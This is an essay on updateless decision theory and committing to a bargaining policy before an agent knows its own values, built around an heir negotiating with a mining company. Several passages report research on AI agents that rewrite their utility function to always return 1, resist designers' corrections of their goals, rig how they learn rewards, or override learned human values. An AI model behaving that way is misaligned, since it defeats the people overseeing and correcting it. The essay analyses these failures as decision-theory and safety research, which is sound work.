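# Committing to a bargaining policy before an agent knows its own values

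## Policies, priors and commitment before learning

Decision theory and bargaining theory usually assume that agents already know what they want, but some agents have to bargain before they know. Suppose an heir has just inherited a river valley, and the mining company upstream wants a contract over the water by the end of the month. The company knows it wants cheap water. After some years of living in the valley and thinking about it, the heir might find that she cares most about farming it, or about leaving it wild, but she can't tell yet. The question is whether she can commit now to a way of bargaining while leaving open what she wants.

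An agent might be able to commit to a bargaining policy before it knows its own values by using an *updateless* decision theory, under which it follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned certain facts. If an agent can choose sensibly before it knows how a coin landed, perhaps it can also do so before it knows its own values.

### Values the agent has not worked out

The heir does not know her *idealized values*, meaning the values she would hold after as much information and reflection as she would want. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a philosophical version of this idea called idealizing subjectivism. On that view, a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if, only if, and because the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. These attitudes include judgments, cares, desires, commitments and plans.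 So the wild valley is intrinsically valuable relative to the heir if a better-informed and more reflective version of her would care about it, whatever she feels now.

The same essay doubts that an agent can treat these values as a moral realist treats moral truth, as something that exists independently and can be approximated. On its view, the agent must at some point choose who to become, and its hypothetical selves can settle the matter only if it lets them. If there is a fact about what the heir would conclude, she can put probabilities on it, roughly as she can on next year's rainfall. Treating unknown values as unknown facts assumes that there is such a fact. If part of the answer is still hers to make, those probabilities start to look like forecasts of her own decisions, which are a stranger basis for bargaining.

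### The updateless rule

A *policy* is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each situation it might face. For example, "sell half the water" is an action, while "sell half the water if the company agrees to keep the river clean, and otherwise sell none" is a policy. It is a *bargaining policy* because it concerns dealings with another agent. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent holds at the standpoint from which it chooses the policy.

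In the textbook picture the agent has no need to choose so early. It learns what it can, revises its probabilities, and then picks the best action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the usual learning rule, conditionalisation: on becoming certain of some proposition, the agent adopts as its new degrees of belief its old ones conditional on that proposition. It also reports a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967, that an expected-utility maximizer who learns in this way will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. An agent of this kind is *updateful*. After observing some evidence e, it chooses the action a that maximizes

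Σ P(outcome | a, e) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes, P is the agent's probability and U its utility. An updateless agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ P(outcome | π) × U(outcome),

with P held at the prior. The evidence e has dropped out of the formula. Wei Dai proposed the theory on the forum LessWrong, and AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, reduces it to a single instruction, to pick the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility.

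An agent can do worse by choosing its actions one at a time than by choosing a whole policy. Imagine an experimenter who flips a coin, shows it to an agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also works out what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. If the agent considers only its answer to heads, and expects that it would have said $10 on tails, it does best to say $10 on heads too. The same reasoning applies to tails, so the agent can settle on $10 for both. An agent that compares whole policies will see that choosing $20 either way pays the most.

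Counterfactual mugging is the standard case in which updateful and updateless agents act differently. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin under terms the agent knows. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
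|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Judged before the toss, being an agent that pays is clearly better, because its expected gain is ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450.

Now suppose the coin lands heads and the agent sees it. An updateful agent conditionalises on this, so tails has probability zero and the $1,000 no longer contributes to its expected utility. It now has to choose between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. Its utility function hasn't changed, only the probabilities it assigns to heads and tails. But because it would refuse on heads, the predictor gives it nothing on tails, and the agent could have foreseen this before the toss.

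The same agent would have agreed to pay if the predictor had asked while the coin was still covered, so a free look at the coin lowered its expected payoff by $450. This loss is consistent with Good's theorem, because the theorem covers only evidence that affects the outcome solely through the agent's own later choice. Here the predictor acts on how the agent responds to the evidence.

Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever policy the agent has, an agent that pays expects 500r − 50 dollars and an agent that refuses expects 500(1 − r), so paying is better whenever the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time. The result also depends on the agent's prior. With a perfect predictor, paying is better only if the agent's prior probability of heads is below 10/11. An updateless agent that began 95 percent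 sure of heads would refuse, and if that prior was a mistake, the rule would give the agent no later chance to correct it.

AlephNeil traces the theory to the philosophical views that there is no difference in principle between a person and a functionally identical automaton, and that all outcomes of a random event occur, in parallel universes. Someone who believes this can regard the predictor's model of the agent as another instance of the agent, so the agent that sees heads is paying $100 so that an equally real counterpart receives $1,000. This justification for paying after heads requires substantial metaphysical assumptions. A simpler argument is that nearly any agent would sign a contract to pay if someone offered it early enough. But this doesn't settle whether an agent that has already seen heads, and was never offered the contract, should act as though it had signed.

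Bargaining often has this structure without the coin. Suppose the mining company can threaten to divert the river unless the heir signs a bad contract. She would lose 10 units of utility by signing and 50 if the river were diverted, and diverting it would be expensive for the company too. If the company can tell that she would give in, it makes the threat and she loses 10. If it can tell that she would refuse, it usually won't threaten her. Even if it still made the threat and carried it out one time in twenty, her expected loss would be only 2.5. Refusing is therefore the better policy before any threat, but once she has been threatened, giving in saves her 40. An updateful heir gives in, and the company threatens her because it can predict this.

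That argument depends mostly on the one-in-twenty figure, which the updateless rule doesn't supply. AlephNeil acknowledges that the theory is a method for a single decision-maker, who has to treat other parties as mechanisms and predict what they will do. It gives little guidance on how two agents should reach a settlement when each is choosing a policy with the other's in mind. If each gains by committing before the other does, they may end up in a *commitment race*, in which both commit before either has thought enough.

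### Updateless is not the same as evidential

Updateless choice is often confused with an older dispute, between causal and evidential decision theory. The usual example of that dispute is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that always holds a thousand dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Evidential decision theorists weigh each act by how likely the outcomes are given that the agent performs it, so they take only the closed box. Causal decision theorists weigh each act by what it would cause, and they take both boxes because the act can't change a prediction already made.

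Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem, due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. After seeing the contents, causal and evidential decision theorists each take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so each tends to find only the thousand dollars. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself before looking would commit to taking one box. Meacham then moves the prediction to before the agent's birth. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes, because her commitment cannot affect a prediction made before she was born.

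So committing early removes the problems caused by updating but does not settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. The same split appears in counterfactual mugging. A causal decision theorist will commit to paying if asked before the predictor examines her, because the commitment will affect what the predictor finds. She will decline if asked after the examination but before anyone uncovers the coin. An evidential decision theorist who takes her choice as strong evidence of the prediction will agree at both points and decline only once she has seen heads. The expression P(outcome | π) in the updateless rule is neutral between the two theories, since each can interpret it in its own way.

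### Sophisticated, resolute and cohesive choice

Philosophers and economists have studied a related problem, called dynamic choice, for decades, mostly with a single agent and no predictor. Two of their terms recur in the literature on commitment. A *sophisticated* chooser forecasts what it will prefer at each later point, rules out any plan it expects to abandon, and takes the best of the rest. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even when another act would better suit its preferences at the time.

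The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) presents Odysseus as the most famous example of someone using force against his future self. He wanted to hear the Sirens but foresaw that he would steer for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Planning around a predicted change of mind in this way is a sophisticated solution. Without rope, a sophisticated Odysseus would take another route and never hear the song, while a resolute Odysseus would keep to his plan and sail past untied.

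The same encyclopedia entry covers Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which is closer to bargaining. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The recipient gets the money hours before the time for drinking and is then free not to drink. A sophisticated chooser knows that by the afternoon it will have no reason to drink, so it can't form the intention and doesn't get the million. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational agent would drink. For them, rationality means acting on the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns, and always choosing the most beneficial act at the moment of acting serves those concerns badly here. Many philosophers find this conclusion so counterintuitive that they count it against the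 view. People disagree in much the same way about paying the mugger.

Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, treats sophisticated and resolute choice as the two standard policies for agents whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility and who are therefore open to dynamic inconsistency. He favours a third policy, "wise choice", which drops the assumption that what is rational at a later point depends only on what still lies ahead. The agent in counterfactual mugging is different because it can satisfy every axiom and still regret, before the toss, what it will do afterwards. Its difficulty arises because another party responds to its policy, and bargainers are usually in the same position.

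Meacham's own proposal starts from a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which is a loss of 10. Taking any given piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had eaten nothing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame her inability to bind herself rather than the theory that guided her, since with that ability she would settle on some finite number of pieces.

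Meacham rejects this. A problem with binding acts added to it is a different problem, he argues, and it is little comfort to learn that Eve would have been all right in some other situation. There are rules that spare her even without binding, and he constructs one. Let a comprehensive strategy, CS, be a function from every decision problem the agent could face to one of the acts available in it. Its *cohesive expected utility* is

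CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic stands for the agent's initial credences, and iu for its initial utilities. The agent performs whichever act the best strategy picks out. In effect it does what it would have bound itself to do, had it been able to. Apart from the notation, this is the updateless rule, in a philosophy journal and with its own name.

A resolute agent needs an earlier plan to stick to, but the heir may never have thought about mining companies until one wrote to her. Meacham's rule requires no earlier plan, foresight or willpower. The heir can work out today what she would have committed to, and do that.

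One problem with the rule is that "initial credences" is ambiguous. It could mean the first credences the agent ever had, which Meacham finds arbitrary. It could also mean the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, which he prefers, or those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The choice among these readings can reverse the verdict, as the 95 percent case shows. The rule also assumes that the agent will stick to the strategy. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the local bar. The strategy "go to the bar and don't drink" scores higher than "stay at home", so the rule favors going, even though she expects to give in once she is there. A sophisticated chooser stays at home. An agent that doubts it will follow its strategy has good reason to prefer sophistication, and an agent that hasn't finished forming its values seems to have more cause for such doubts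 than most.

### Learning under a fixed policy

An updateless agent can learn anything and act on what it learns, though the name may suggest otherwise. A policy is a function from situations to actions, and the agent's information is part of its situation. Meacham says of his own rule that the agent's current credences play no part in ranking the strategies, but a strategy can recommend different acts to agents with different credences. An updateless agent keeps fixed which action goes with which discovery, whereas an updateful agent reconsiders this each time it learns something.

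Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* describes a powerful AI system that starts out uncertain about human values. Its designers have narrowed them down to two equally likely candidates, puppies and rainbows. If humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90 and a universe full of rainbows is worth nothing. The system can find out which is true within three seconds of starting up. Always making puppies has an expected value of 45, always making rainbows has 50, and finding out what humans value and then making it has 95. An updateless system uses its prior to choose the last policy, so an observer couldn't tell it from a system that updates. This result depends on each candidate set of values counting only what happens in the world where it is the true one.

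An agent with a *conditional policy* decides now how its actions will depend on what it later learns, including what it learns about its own values. For example, the heir could decide to sell no water above the falls if she turns out to care most about the wild river, and to sell the winter flow if she turns out to care most about farming. She would then be committed without having decided which of the two she cares about more. But she would give up the freedom to change the policy later, when she understands more about rivers or mining companies. People who work on these theories disagree about how much an agent can safely learn before committing to such a policy.

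### The utility function in the formula

Every calculation so far has needed a number for how good each outcome is, and all except Demski's example have assumed a single set of numbers. Refusing to give in to threats was the better policy for the heir because signing counted as a loss of 10 and losing the river as a loss of 50. Those figures may be about right if she cares about farming, but they could be far off if she turns out to care only about a wild river, and a different policy might then be better.

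Meacham states this assumption when he asks whether a decision rule is *self-recommending*, meaning that an agent who follows it would also judge it a good rule to adopt. He limits the test to agents who learn by conditionalisation, are almost certain that they will follow the rule, and have static utilities. He explains the last limit with an agent who now values only the happiness of sentient beings but expects to value only money later. Judged by her current values, the best strategy keeps promoting happiness after she has stopped caring about it. No decision rule that serves her later preferences will look good to her now, and Meacham doesn't think this counts against the rule. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, a related question that they study for safety purposes. They sketch basic results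 for expected-utility maximizers under several versions of updateless decision theory.

Meacham gives a second version of his formula, which replaces the agent's initial utilities with its current ones and its initial credences with its present best estimate of what they might have been. The switch from initial to current utilities makes no difference for an agent whose utilities are static. But for the agent who will come to love money, the first formula requires her to go on serving happiness, while the second lets her turn to money. Neither version was designed for the heir, who is trying to find out what her values are rather than exchanging one set for another, and who has no finished utility function, initial or current, to put into the sum. The standard theory assumes that the agent knows its utility function and that the function stays the same between choosing a policy and acting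 on it, but an agent that bargains while its values are still open has to choose without such a function.

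## How values that are not yet known enter the choice of policy

In one version of updateless decision theory, an agent that has to act goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, spends a little time there looking for the policy that scores best by its present utility function, and then applies that policy to everything it knows now. In the earlier state it has less information and less time to think, but the same utility function. The researcher Richard Ngo finds this odd, and asks how an agent could know what it cares about if it goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is.

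This question doesn't arise in versions of the theory that assume a single unchanging preference, but those versions don't help the heir, because she can't consult her idealized values yet.

### Three attempts to leave the values open

Ngo's first attempt makes the utility function an input to the policy, which then has the form P(Y, U), where Y is what the agent knows and U is its utility function. The heir's conditional rule about selling water has this form, and she can write it down without knowing U. But she lacks a way to rank such rules, because a good rule has to do well by all the utility functions she might turn out to have, and there is no canonical way to add them up.

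Suppose the company offers her two long contracts and she must sign one today. She has two *value hypotheses*, meaning candidates for what her idealized values are, and she thinks them equally likely. The first contract is better by 10 units if she cares about farming, and the second is better by 4 if she cares about the wild river. Weighting each advantage by its probability gives 5 for the first contract and 2 for the second, so the first has the higher expected utility. But multiplying every number in a utility function by the same positive constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If she multiplies the wild-river numbers by 3, the second contract's weighted advantage becomes 6, and it now has the higher expected utility even though her preferences under each hypothesis are the same as before.

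She avoids this problem if she can wait to choose until she learns what she values. Her best rule is then to take the first contract if she cares about farming and the second if she cares about the wild river, whatever the scales of the two hypotheses. She has to compare the scales only when a single action must serve both hypotheses, or when what she does under one affects how well she does under the other.

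In his second attempt, Ngo had the agent choose both a policy P and a value-learning procedure V from its earlier standpoint. V takes what the agent knows and returns a utility function, on a scale that allows comparison. The agent looks for the pair (P, V) whose actions score highest by the utility functions that V returns, averaged over the situations it expects to meet. Ngo withdrew this version. It fails because the agent will choose a V that rates every outcome as perfect, which makes all policies score equally well.

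*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers agents that can rewrite their own goals. It calls an agent hedonistic if the agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The paper proves that, when utility runs from 0 to 1 at each step, no policy is better for a hedonistic agent than adopting a function that always returns 1. In its example, a program that is supposed to play chess finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. The program types in one that always returns 1 and then has no reason to play good chess.

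In Ngo's third version, the agent goes back to an earlier set of preferences, U′, as well as an earlier state of knowledge. U′ includes preferences about how the agent's values should develop, and the agent picks P and V together to maximize U′. A procedure that returns "everything is perfect" now scores badly, because the heir as she is today doesn't want to become someone who would be content with any river.

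This helps, but it can also stop the agent from learning. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent will make only harmless changes to itself if it foresees their effects and judges the future by its current utility function. They also point out that such an agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. So a lot depends on what U′ contains. If the heir leans slightly towards farming today, and U′ records only that, the best V for her always returns "farming". U′ has to include something like a wish to act on whatever she would care about after living in the valley and thinking about it, and this wish has to outweigh her present leaning.

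The heir must already have that wish, so she can't leave all of her values open. She can leave open what she wants from the river only if she has fixed how she wants to find out. Ngo accepts that his proposal moves updateless decision theory closer to an ethical theory. He doubts that letting an earlier standpoint change an agent's utility function is much stranger than letting it change the agent's policy, since people acquire their values through some process anyway. But he mainly came away suspicious of the whole picture in which an agent returns to a less informed version of itself and lets that version make commitments.

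### Treating the verdict on values as an observation

Martín Soto, who discussed the proposal with Ngo, replied that formally it adds nothing new, because ordinary updateless decision theory already covers the case. Once someone has specified V, the agent can treat its output as one more observation. The agent maximizes a single variable U, and it may learn that dogs contribute a lot to U, or that apples do.

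Ngo objected that no such observation channel exists, because experience doesn't reveal utilities until someone has specified a procedure for deriving them from it. Soto agreed, and complained that the model puts everything difficult inside that procedure. The model suits an agent whose values are already rigid, but people build up their values slowly, while their concepts and ways of planning also change. Even if V were as elaborate as a copy of the agent thinking about ethics for years, the model would still treat it as a box that returns an answer.

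Soto's formal point is useful for bargaining because it means the heir can commit to acting on V's verdict before she knows what it is. But she has to choose V now. If she can't say what would count as having reflected properly, her policy is incomplete, and the mining company can't predict what she will do.

Treating the verdict as an observation also requires that the agent's own actions not determine what it observes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to pursue while they are already pursuing it. In its running example, a child choosing between becoming a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts that parent's answer. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1.

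Suppose the parents agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which one. The child can learn which world it is in by asking either of them. This kind of learning is called *uninfluenceable*, because the reward function depends only on the environment. Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child that wants a high score asks the mother. This process is *riggable*, and the child learns nothing from it, since it picks its career by picking whom to ask.

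In a less obvious case between these two, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't shift the odds by choosing whom to ask, so the process is *unriggable*. But when the parents would disagree, no fact about the world determines which career is right, and agents can exploit this. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward to depend on the other side winning. The switch leaves the probability of being rewarded for a white win at one half, but the program makes it anyway because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

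If some fact about the heir settles what she would conclude, she would reach the same conclusion wherever in the valley she spent her years. But perhaps she would come to love farming if she lived in the farmhouse, and wildness if she lived in a cabin by the falls. In that case, whoever chooses the house chooses her values, and the mining company might even offer to pay the rent to influence them. A policy of acting on what she concludes needs some protection against this, and the easiest protection is to specify early what kind of reflection counts.

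### The sandwich objection

An agent that evaluates everything from its prior may seem unable to use even a plain fact that settles what it prefers. MacAskill (2019) raises this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, tells an agent to consider what would follow from each possible output of the algorithm it runs. Demski had commented on a draft that the theory should do well when expected utility is calculated from the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill answered with a choice between avocado and hummus sandwiches. His prior was that he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and has evidence that he prefers hummus. He argues that avocado has the higher expected utility by his prior, yet he should obviously eat the hummus.

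Demski replied that the best policy by that prior is to take whichever sandwich you like. Liking hummus and liking avocado are different states of information, so a policy chosen using the prior can have you eat hummus if you learn that you prefer it and avocado otherwise. Suppose the prior probability of preferring avocado was 70 percent, and the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. Always eating avocado then has an expected value of 0.7, always eating hummus has 0.3, and eating the one you turn out to prefer has 1.

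This answers the objection as MacAskill states it. He compares two acts from the standpoint of the prior, but an updateless agent compares policies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes the general point that an agent that selects policies can always act as though it were conditioning on its observations, but the reverse isn't always true.

But Demski also says that choosing the best policy is equivalent to updating in this case, though not in every case. The two are equivalent here because nobody in the world where MacAskill likes avocado responds to what he would eat in the world where he likes hummus. They differ in counterfactual mugging, where the predictor's payment on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. A reader of Demski's reply pointed out that people come to like what they eat often, so even in the sandwich case, someone who expects many more lunches might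 do best to eat the sandwich he currently likes less. His tastes would then depend partly on his policy, as the child's career did.

### Puppies and rainbows

The sandwich case has no predictor, and each set of tastes concerns only the lunch its owner actually eats. *Geometric UDT* shows that removing the second feature is enough to stop an agent from acting on the values it learns. In its second version of the example, an AI system can find out whether humans value puppies (worth 90) or rainbows (worth 100), each equally likely. Puppies are worth less because they are harder to make.

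The system has four policies. In the first version, only what the system makes in the world where a hypothesis is true counts under that hypothesis. In the second, what it makes in both worlds counts equally under each hypothesis.

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts its own world only | Each hypothesis counts both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
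| Find out, then make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Find out, then make what humans value | 95 | 95 |

The first version again favours finding out one's values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind. Decision theory has long offered guarantees about the value of learning facts, and the paper extends one to agents who are still refining their values. Under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility.

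In the second version, always making rainbows is worth 200 if humans value rainbows, 100 from each world, and nothing if they don't, so its expected value is 100. Making what humans value still has an expected value of 95. It yields 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies, since the other world adds nothing in either case. An updateless system therefore makes rainbows whatever it finds out. The third row may be more disturbing, because the system could discover exactly what humans value, do the opposite, and still score 95. Under each hypothesis, the full payoff would come from the world where the other hypothesis is true.

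In the world where humans value puppies, making puppies adds ½ × 90 = 45 to the expected total. In the first version, making rainbows there adds nothing. In the second version, rainbows made in this world also count under the rainbow hypothesis, so making them adds ½ × 100 = 50, which is more than puppies add. The system therefore makes rainbows, even though it has just learned that humans want puppies.

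Equal concern for both worlds is an extreme assumption, and with these payoffs the result needs something close to it. If the rainbow hypothesis gives the puppy world only a fraction λ of the weight it gives its own, rainbows there add 50λ, and the system ignores what it learns only when λ is above 0.9. The threshold falls as the payoffs move apart, and would be 0.3 if puppies were worth 30. The result can hold even if the puppy hypothesis gives the rainbow world no weight. The system makes rainbows in the puppy world because the rainbow hypothesis values that world more, on the system's scale, than the puppy hypothesis does.

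Ngo had no canonical way to choose that scale. In the first version it doesn't matter, because each world is valued under a single hypothesis, and doubling the puppy numbers leaves the best policy unchanged. In the second version, doubling them makes puppies worth 180, and the system then fills both worlds with puppies.

### How values reach into other worlds

The second version may seem to make no sense, because if humans value puppies, there is no rainbow-valuing humanity somewhere else to count.

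A utility function scores a world by what is true in that world. *Geometric UDT* includes the fact about human values among those truths, and this fact determines whether the function counts puppies or rainbows. If the function counted only the puppies or rainbows physically present, each hypothesis's score would depend only on what happens in its own world. But a world can also contain truths about what would have happened otherwise. Someone in the puppy world might work out in detail what the system would have done in the rainbow world, or simulate it. Mathematics alone may be enough, since a sufficiently complete set of mathematical truths includes a description of both worlds, or a good approximation. Demski calls such truths "windows to other worlds", and calls a hypothesis whose score depends on them a "nosy neighbor".

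One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed mathematical rules. Someone who cares about puppy-like patterns in this grid, including patterns no computer has ever displayed, cares about something that need not exist in any physical world. None of this requires believing that other possible worlds are real.

Many ordinary values, including moral convictions, extend to worlds where the person holds different values. A vegetarian who thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food doesn't usually think it would have been fine for her to do so if she had come to the opposite conclusion. Someone who condemns torture might hope that a society which had decided in favour of it would accidentally fail to carry it out. Tastes such as a liking for hummus usually don't extend this way, since the person has no wish to eat hummus in the case where he turns out to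 dislike it.

Some convictions seem to apply across possible worlds but turn out to involve only ordinary uncertainty about facts. If a vegetarian would happily eat cows in a world where they had no feelings, she cares about feelings and needs to know whether cows have them. Her value applies across worlds only if it still holds in a world where the cows are the same and only her own verdict about them differs.

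The heir might like a wild river because it would suit the life she will want to lead, in which case she has no objection to a farmed valley if she turns out to be a farmer. Or she might conclude that the river deserves to run free, even in the case where longer reflection had made her a farmer. Idealizing subjectivism allows this, because her idealized self may care about the river itself, whoever the heir becomes. So confining value hypotheses to their own worlds is a substantial assumption about her values. Demski considers assigning probability zero to hypotheses that aren't confined this way, but rejects the idea because human values may well not be confined either.

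### Whether the system is making a mistake

A reader of *Geometric UDT* objected that always making rainbows is the right answer. The reader argued that if neither hypothesis about the agent's values makes it matter which world the rainbows or puppies are in, the agent gains nothing by finding out which world it is in. Rainbows are also easier to make. The reader suspected that the example looks wrong because people want to work out their values by some good process, and don't treat them as an unknown quantity to average over.

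Demski replied that an even split between puppies and rainbows can mean two things. If it is the best description of what humans want, the system should make rainbows. If it describes uncertainty about true values that humans can't yet state, the system should ideally serve those true values. The reader answered that adding equal concern for both worlds leads back to making rainbows. Demski then argued that a system that bargains between the hypotheses, with the learning policy as the fallback, is guaranteed to do better by the true values, whatever they are.

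The second column of the table doesn't support a guarantee that strong. If humans value puppies, serving them after finding out is worth 90, and making rainbows everywhere is worth nothing. But if humans value rainbows in both worlds, serving them after finding out is worth 100, and making rainbows everywhere is worth 200. To do better on both counts, bargaining from that fallback would have to give each hypothesis at least its fallback value, and it couldn't give the rainbow hypothesis 200 without leaving the puppy hypothesis nothing. Learning does ensure that both possible humanities get something. Avoiding catastrophe is a good reason to prefer learning, but someone who maximizes expected utility has already accepted that risk.

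This is harder to accept than the $100 loss in counterfactual mugging because more is at stake. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), an earlier essay by Demski, describes a mugger who returns a week later and asks for payment again on the basis of the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal odds, so the calculation that justified the first payment also justifies the second. In the same way, a fact about human values affects every decision the system makes. If humans value puppies, the system loses every time, and there are no later tosses to make up for the losses.

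### Caring only about one's own outputs

Another reader of *Geometric UDT* suggested a simple fix. This reader thought the designers had given the system the wrong preference. They told it to maximize, across all worlds, whatever pattern it would find in humans, when they should have told it to prefer that its own outputs match the pattern it actually finds. In the puppy world, it would then care about making puppies there and have no view about what it should have made in the rainbow world. This restores the first column of the table, so finding out and serving humans scores 95 and wins. The heir could likewise adopt the rule that her conduct should suit whatever values she turns out to have, and that a value hypothesis carries no weight in how she lives if it is false.

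She would give up something if her true values do extend to other worlds. Humans who cared about both worlds might want their machine to accept a small loss in its own world for a large gain in the other, which the repaired system would never do. Suppose puppies are easier to make in the rainbow world and rainbows are easier to make in the puppy world, so that in each world making what humans value yields 60 and making the other thing yields 100. If both hypotheses count both worlds equally, the swap yields 100 under each of them, but the repaired system rules it out and yields only 60.

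The repair also doesn't protect the process of learning what people value. The figure of 95 assumes that each of the two hypotheses has a probability of one half, fixed by facts the system can't alter. A system that could turn people into rainbow-lovers before measuring what they love would produce outputs that match the pattern it finds, and would score 100. The repair therefore requires the learning to be uninfluenceable, in the sense Armstrong and colleagues define.

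Other agents can also connect the worlds, even when each hypothesis values only what happens in its own world. In a footnote to *Geometric UDT*, Demski imagines a powerful being in the puppy world that simulates what the system would do in the rainbow world, and creates or destroys puppies accordingly. The system's policy for the rainbow world then affects how many puppies exist in the puppy world, so it matters under the puppy hypothesis. Bargaining partners can have the same effect without simulating anything.

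Suppose the mining company can't tell whether the heir will turn out to be a farmer or a lover of wild rivers, and will threaten to divert the river only if it thinks she will probably give in. She might sign as a farmer, but never as a lover of wild rivers. If the company thinks she is more likely to be a farmer, her willingness to sign as a farmer exposes her to the threat whichever she turns out to be. Committing to refuse even as a farmer would prevent the threat. To decide whether that is worth the risk to the farm, she has to weigh what a farmer stands to lose against what a lover of wild rivers stands to gain, which requires a probability for each hypothesis and a common scale.

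## What prior over one's own future values the choice needs

Suppose the heir can commit to refusing the company's threats even if she turns out to be a farmer. Committing would leave her 5 units worse off in expectation if she is a farmer and 20 units better off if she loves the wild river. If q is the probability she assigns to being a farmer, she does better by committing when 20(1 − q) > 5q, which means q < 0.8.

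To use this rule, she needs three things from her prior. The first is *credences*, the probabilities she gives to the value hypotheses. The second is a common scale for comparing a farmer's 5 units with the 20 units of someone who loves the wild river. If a farmer's units counted double, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 2/3. The third is a standpoint, which settles how much of what she knows she sets aside when she works out q. If she uses everything she knows today, she may be 90 percent sure that she will turn out to be a farmer, in which case she won't commit. If she uses only what she knew on the day she inherited the valley, she may find the two equally likely, in which case she will commit.

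Credence and scale have the same effect on her choice. Halving the odds that she is a farmer changes it exactly as much as halving the size of a farmer's units, so nobody could tell from her behaviour which she had done. In the discussion below *Geometric UDT*, Demski says that preferences always depend on probabilities and utilities together, and that in an updateless theory a probability begins to look like a measure of how much the agent cares about a possibility. The two still differ, because the heir can learn from years in the valley that she had the odds wrong, but she cannot learn from observing the river how many units of farming equal one unit of wildness.

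### How far back to go

Under updateless theories, an agent chooses from an earlier standpoint, but the theories don't specify how early. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has no doubts about judging decisions from roughly what he knew in 2012. He asks, without answering, whether he should go back further, to 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments, or to an idealized version of his first coherent state of knowledge. He also asks about positions in which he would be mostly ignorant of the content of his values or wouldn't know basic arithmetic. Ngo, who cites the passage, says it is the only discussion of updateless decision theory he has seen in which the agent might set aside what it cares about as well as what it knows.

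The value of the heir's commitment depends on which prior she uses. On the day she inherited, when she thought she was as likely as not to be a farmer, it was worth ½ × 20 − ½ × 5 = 7.5 units. Today, when she is 90 percent sure she is a farmer, it is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5. If she now acts on the earlier odds, she expects to lose 2.5 units.

A contributor to a forum debate about very updateless AI systems made a similar objection. By the time an agent could make itself ignore its own values, it would probably know what they were and so have no incentive to do it. This applies only partly to the heir, because she doesn't know her values yet. But she already leans one way, and the more she leans, the more she would give up by acting as if she didn't. Her best time to commit is before she has formed much of an opinion, but that is also when she has the least to base her credences on.

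### What fixes the credences

If the heir goes back to near-ignorance about her values, she gives up most of her evidence about how likely each hypothesis is. She might then give equal credence to two hypotheses, farming and the wild river, which makes q one half, so she commits. But she could just as well list orchards, dairy, wheat, sheep and rice as separate hypotheses beside the wild river. Equal credence then gives farming of some kind a probability of 5/6, which is above 0.8, so she doesn't commit, even though she has learned nothing new about herself.

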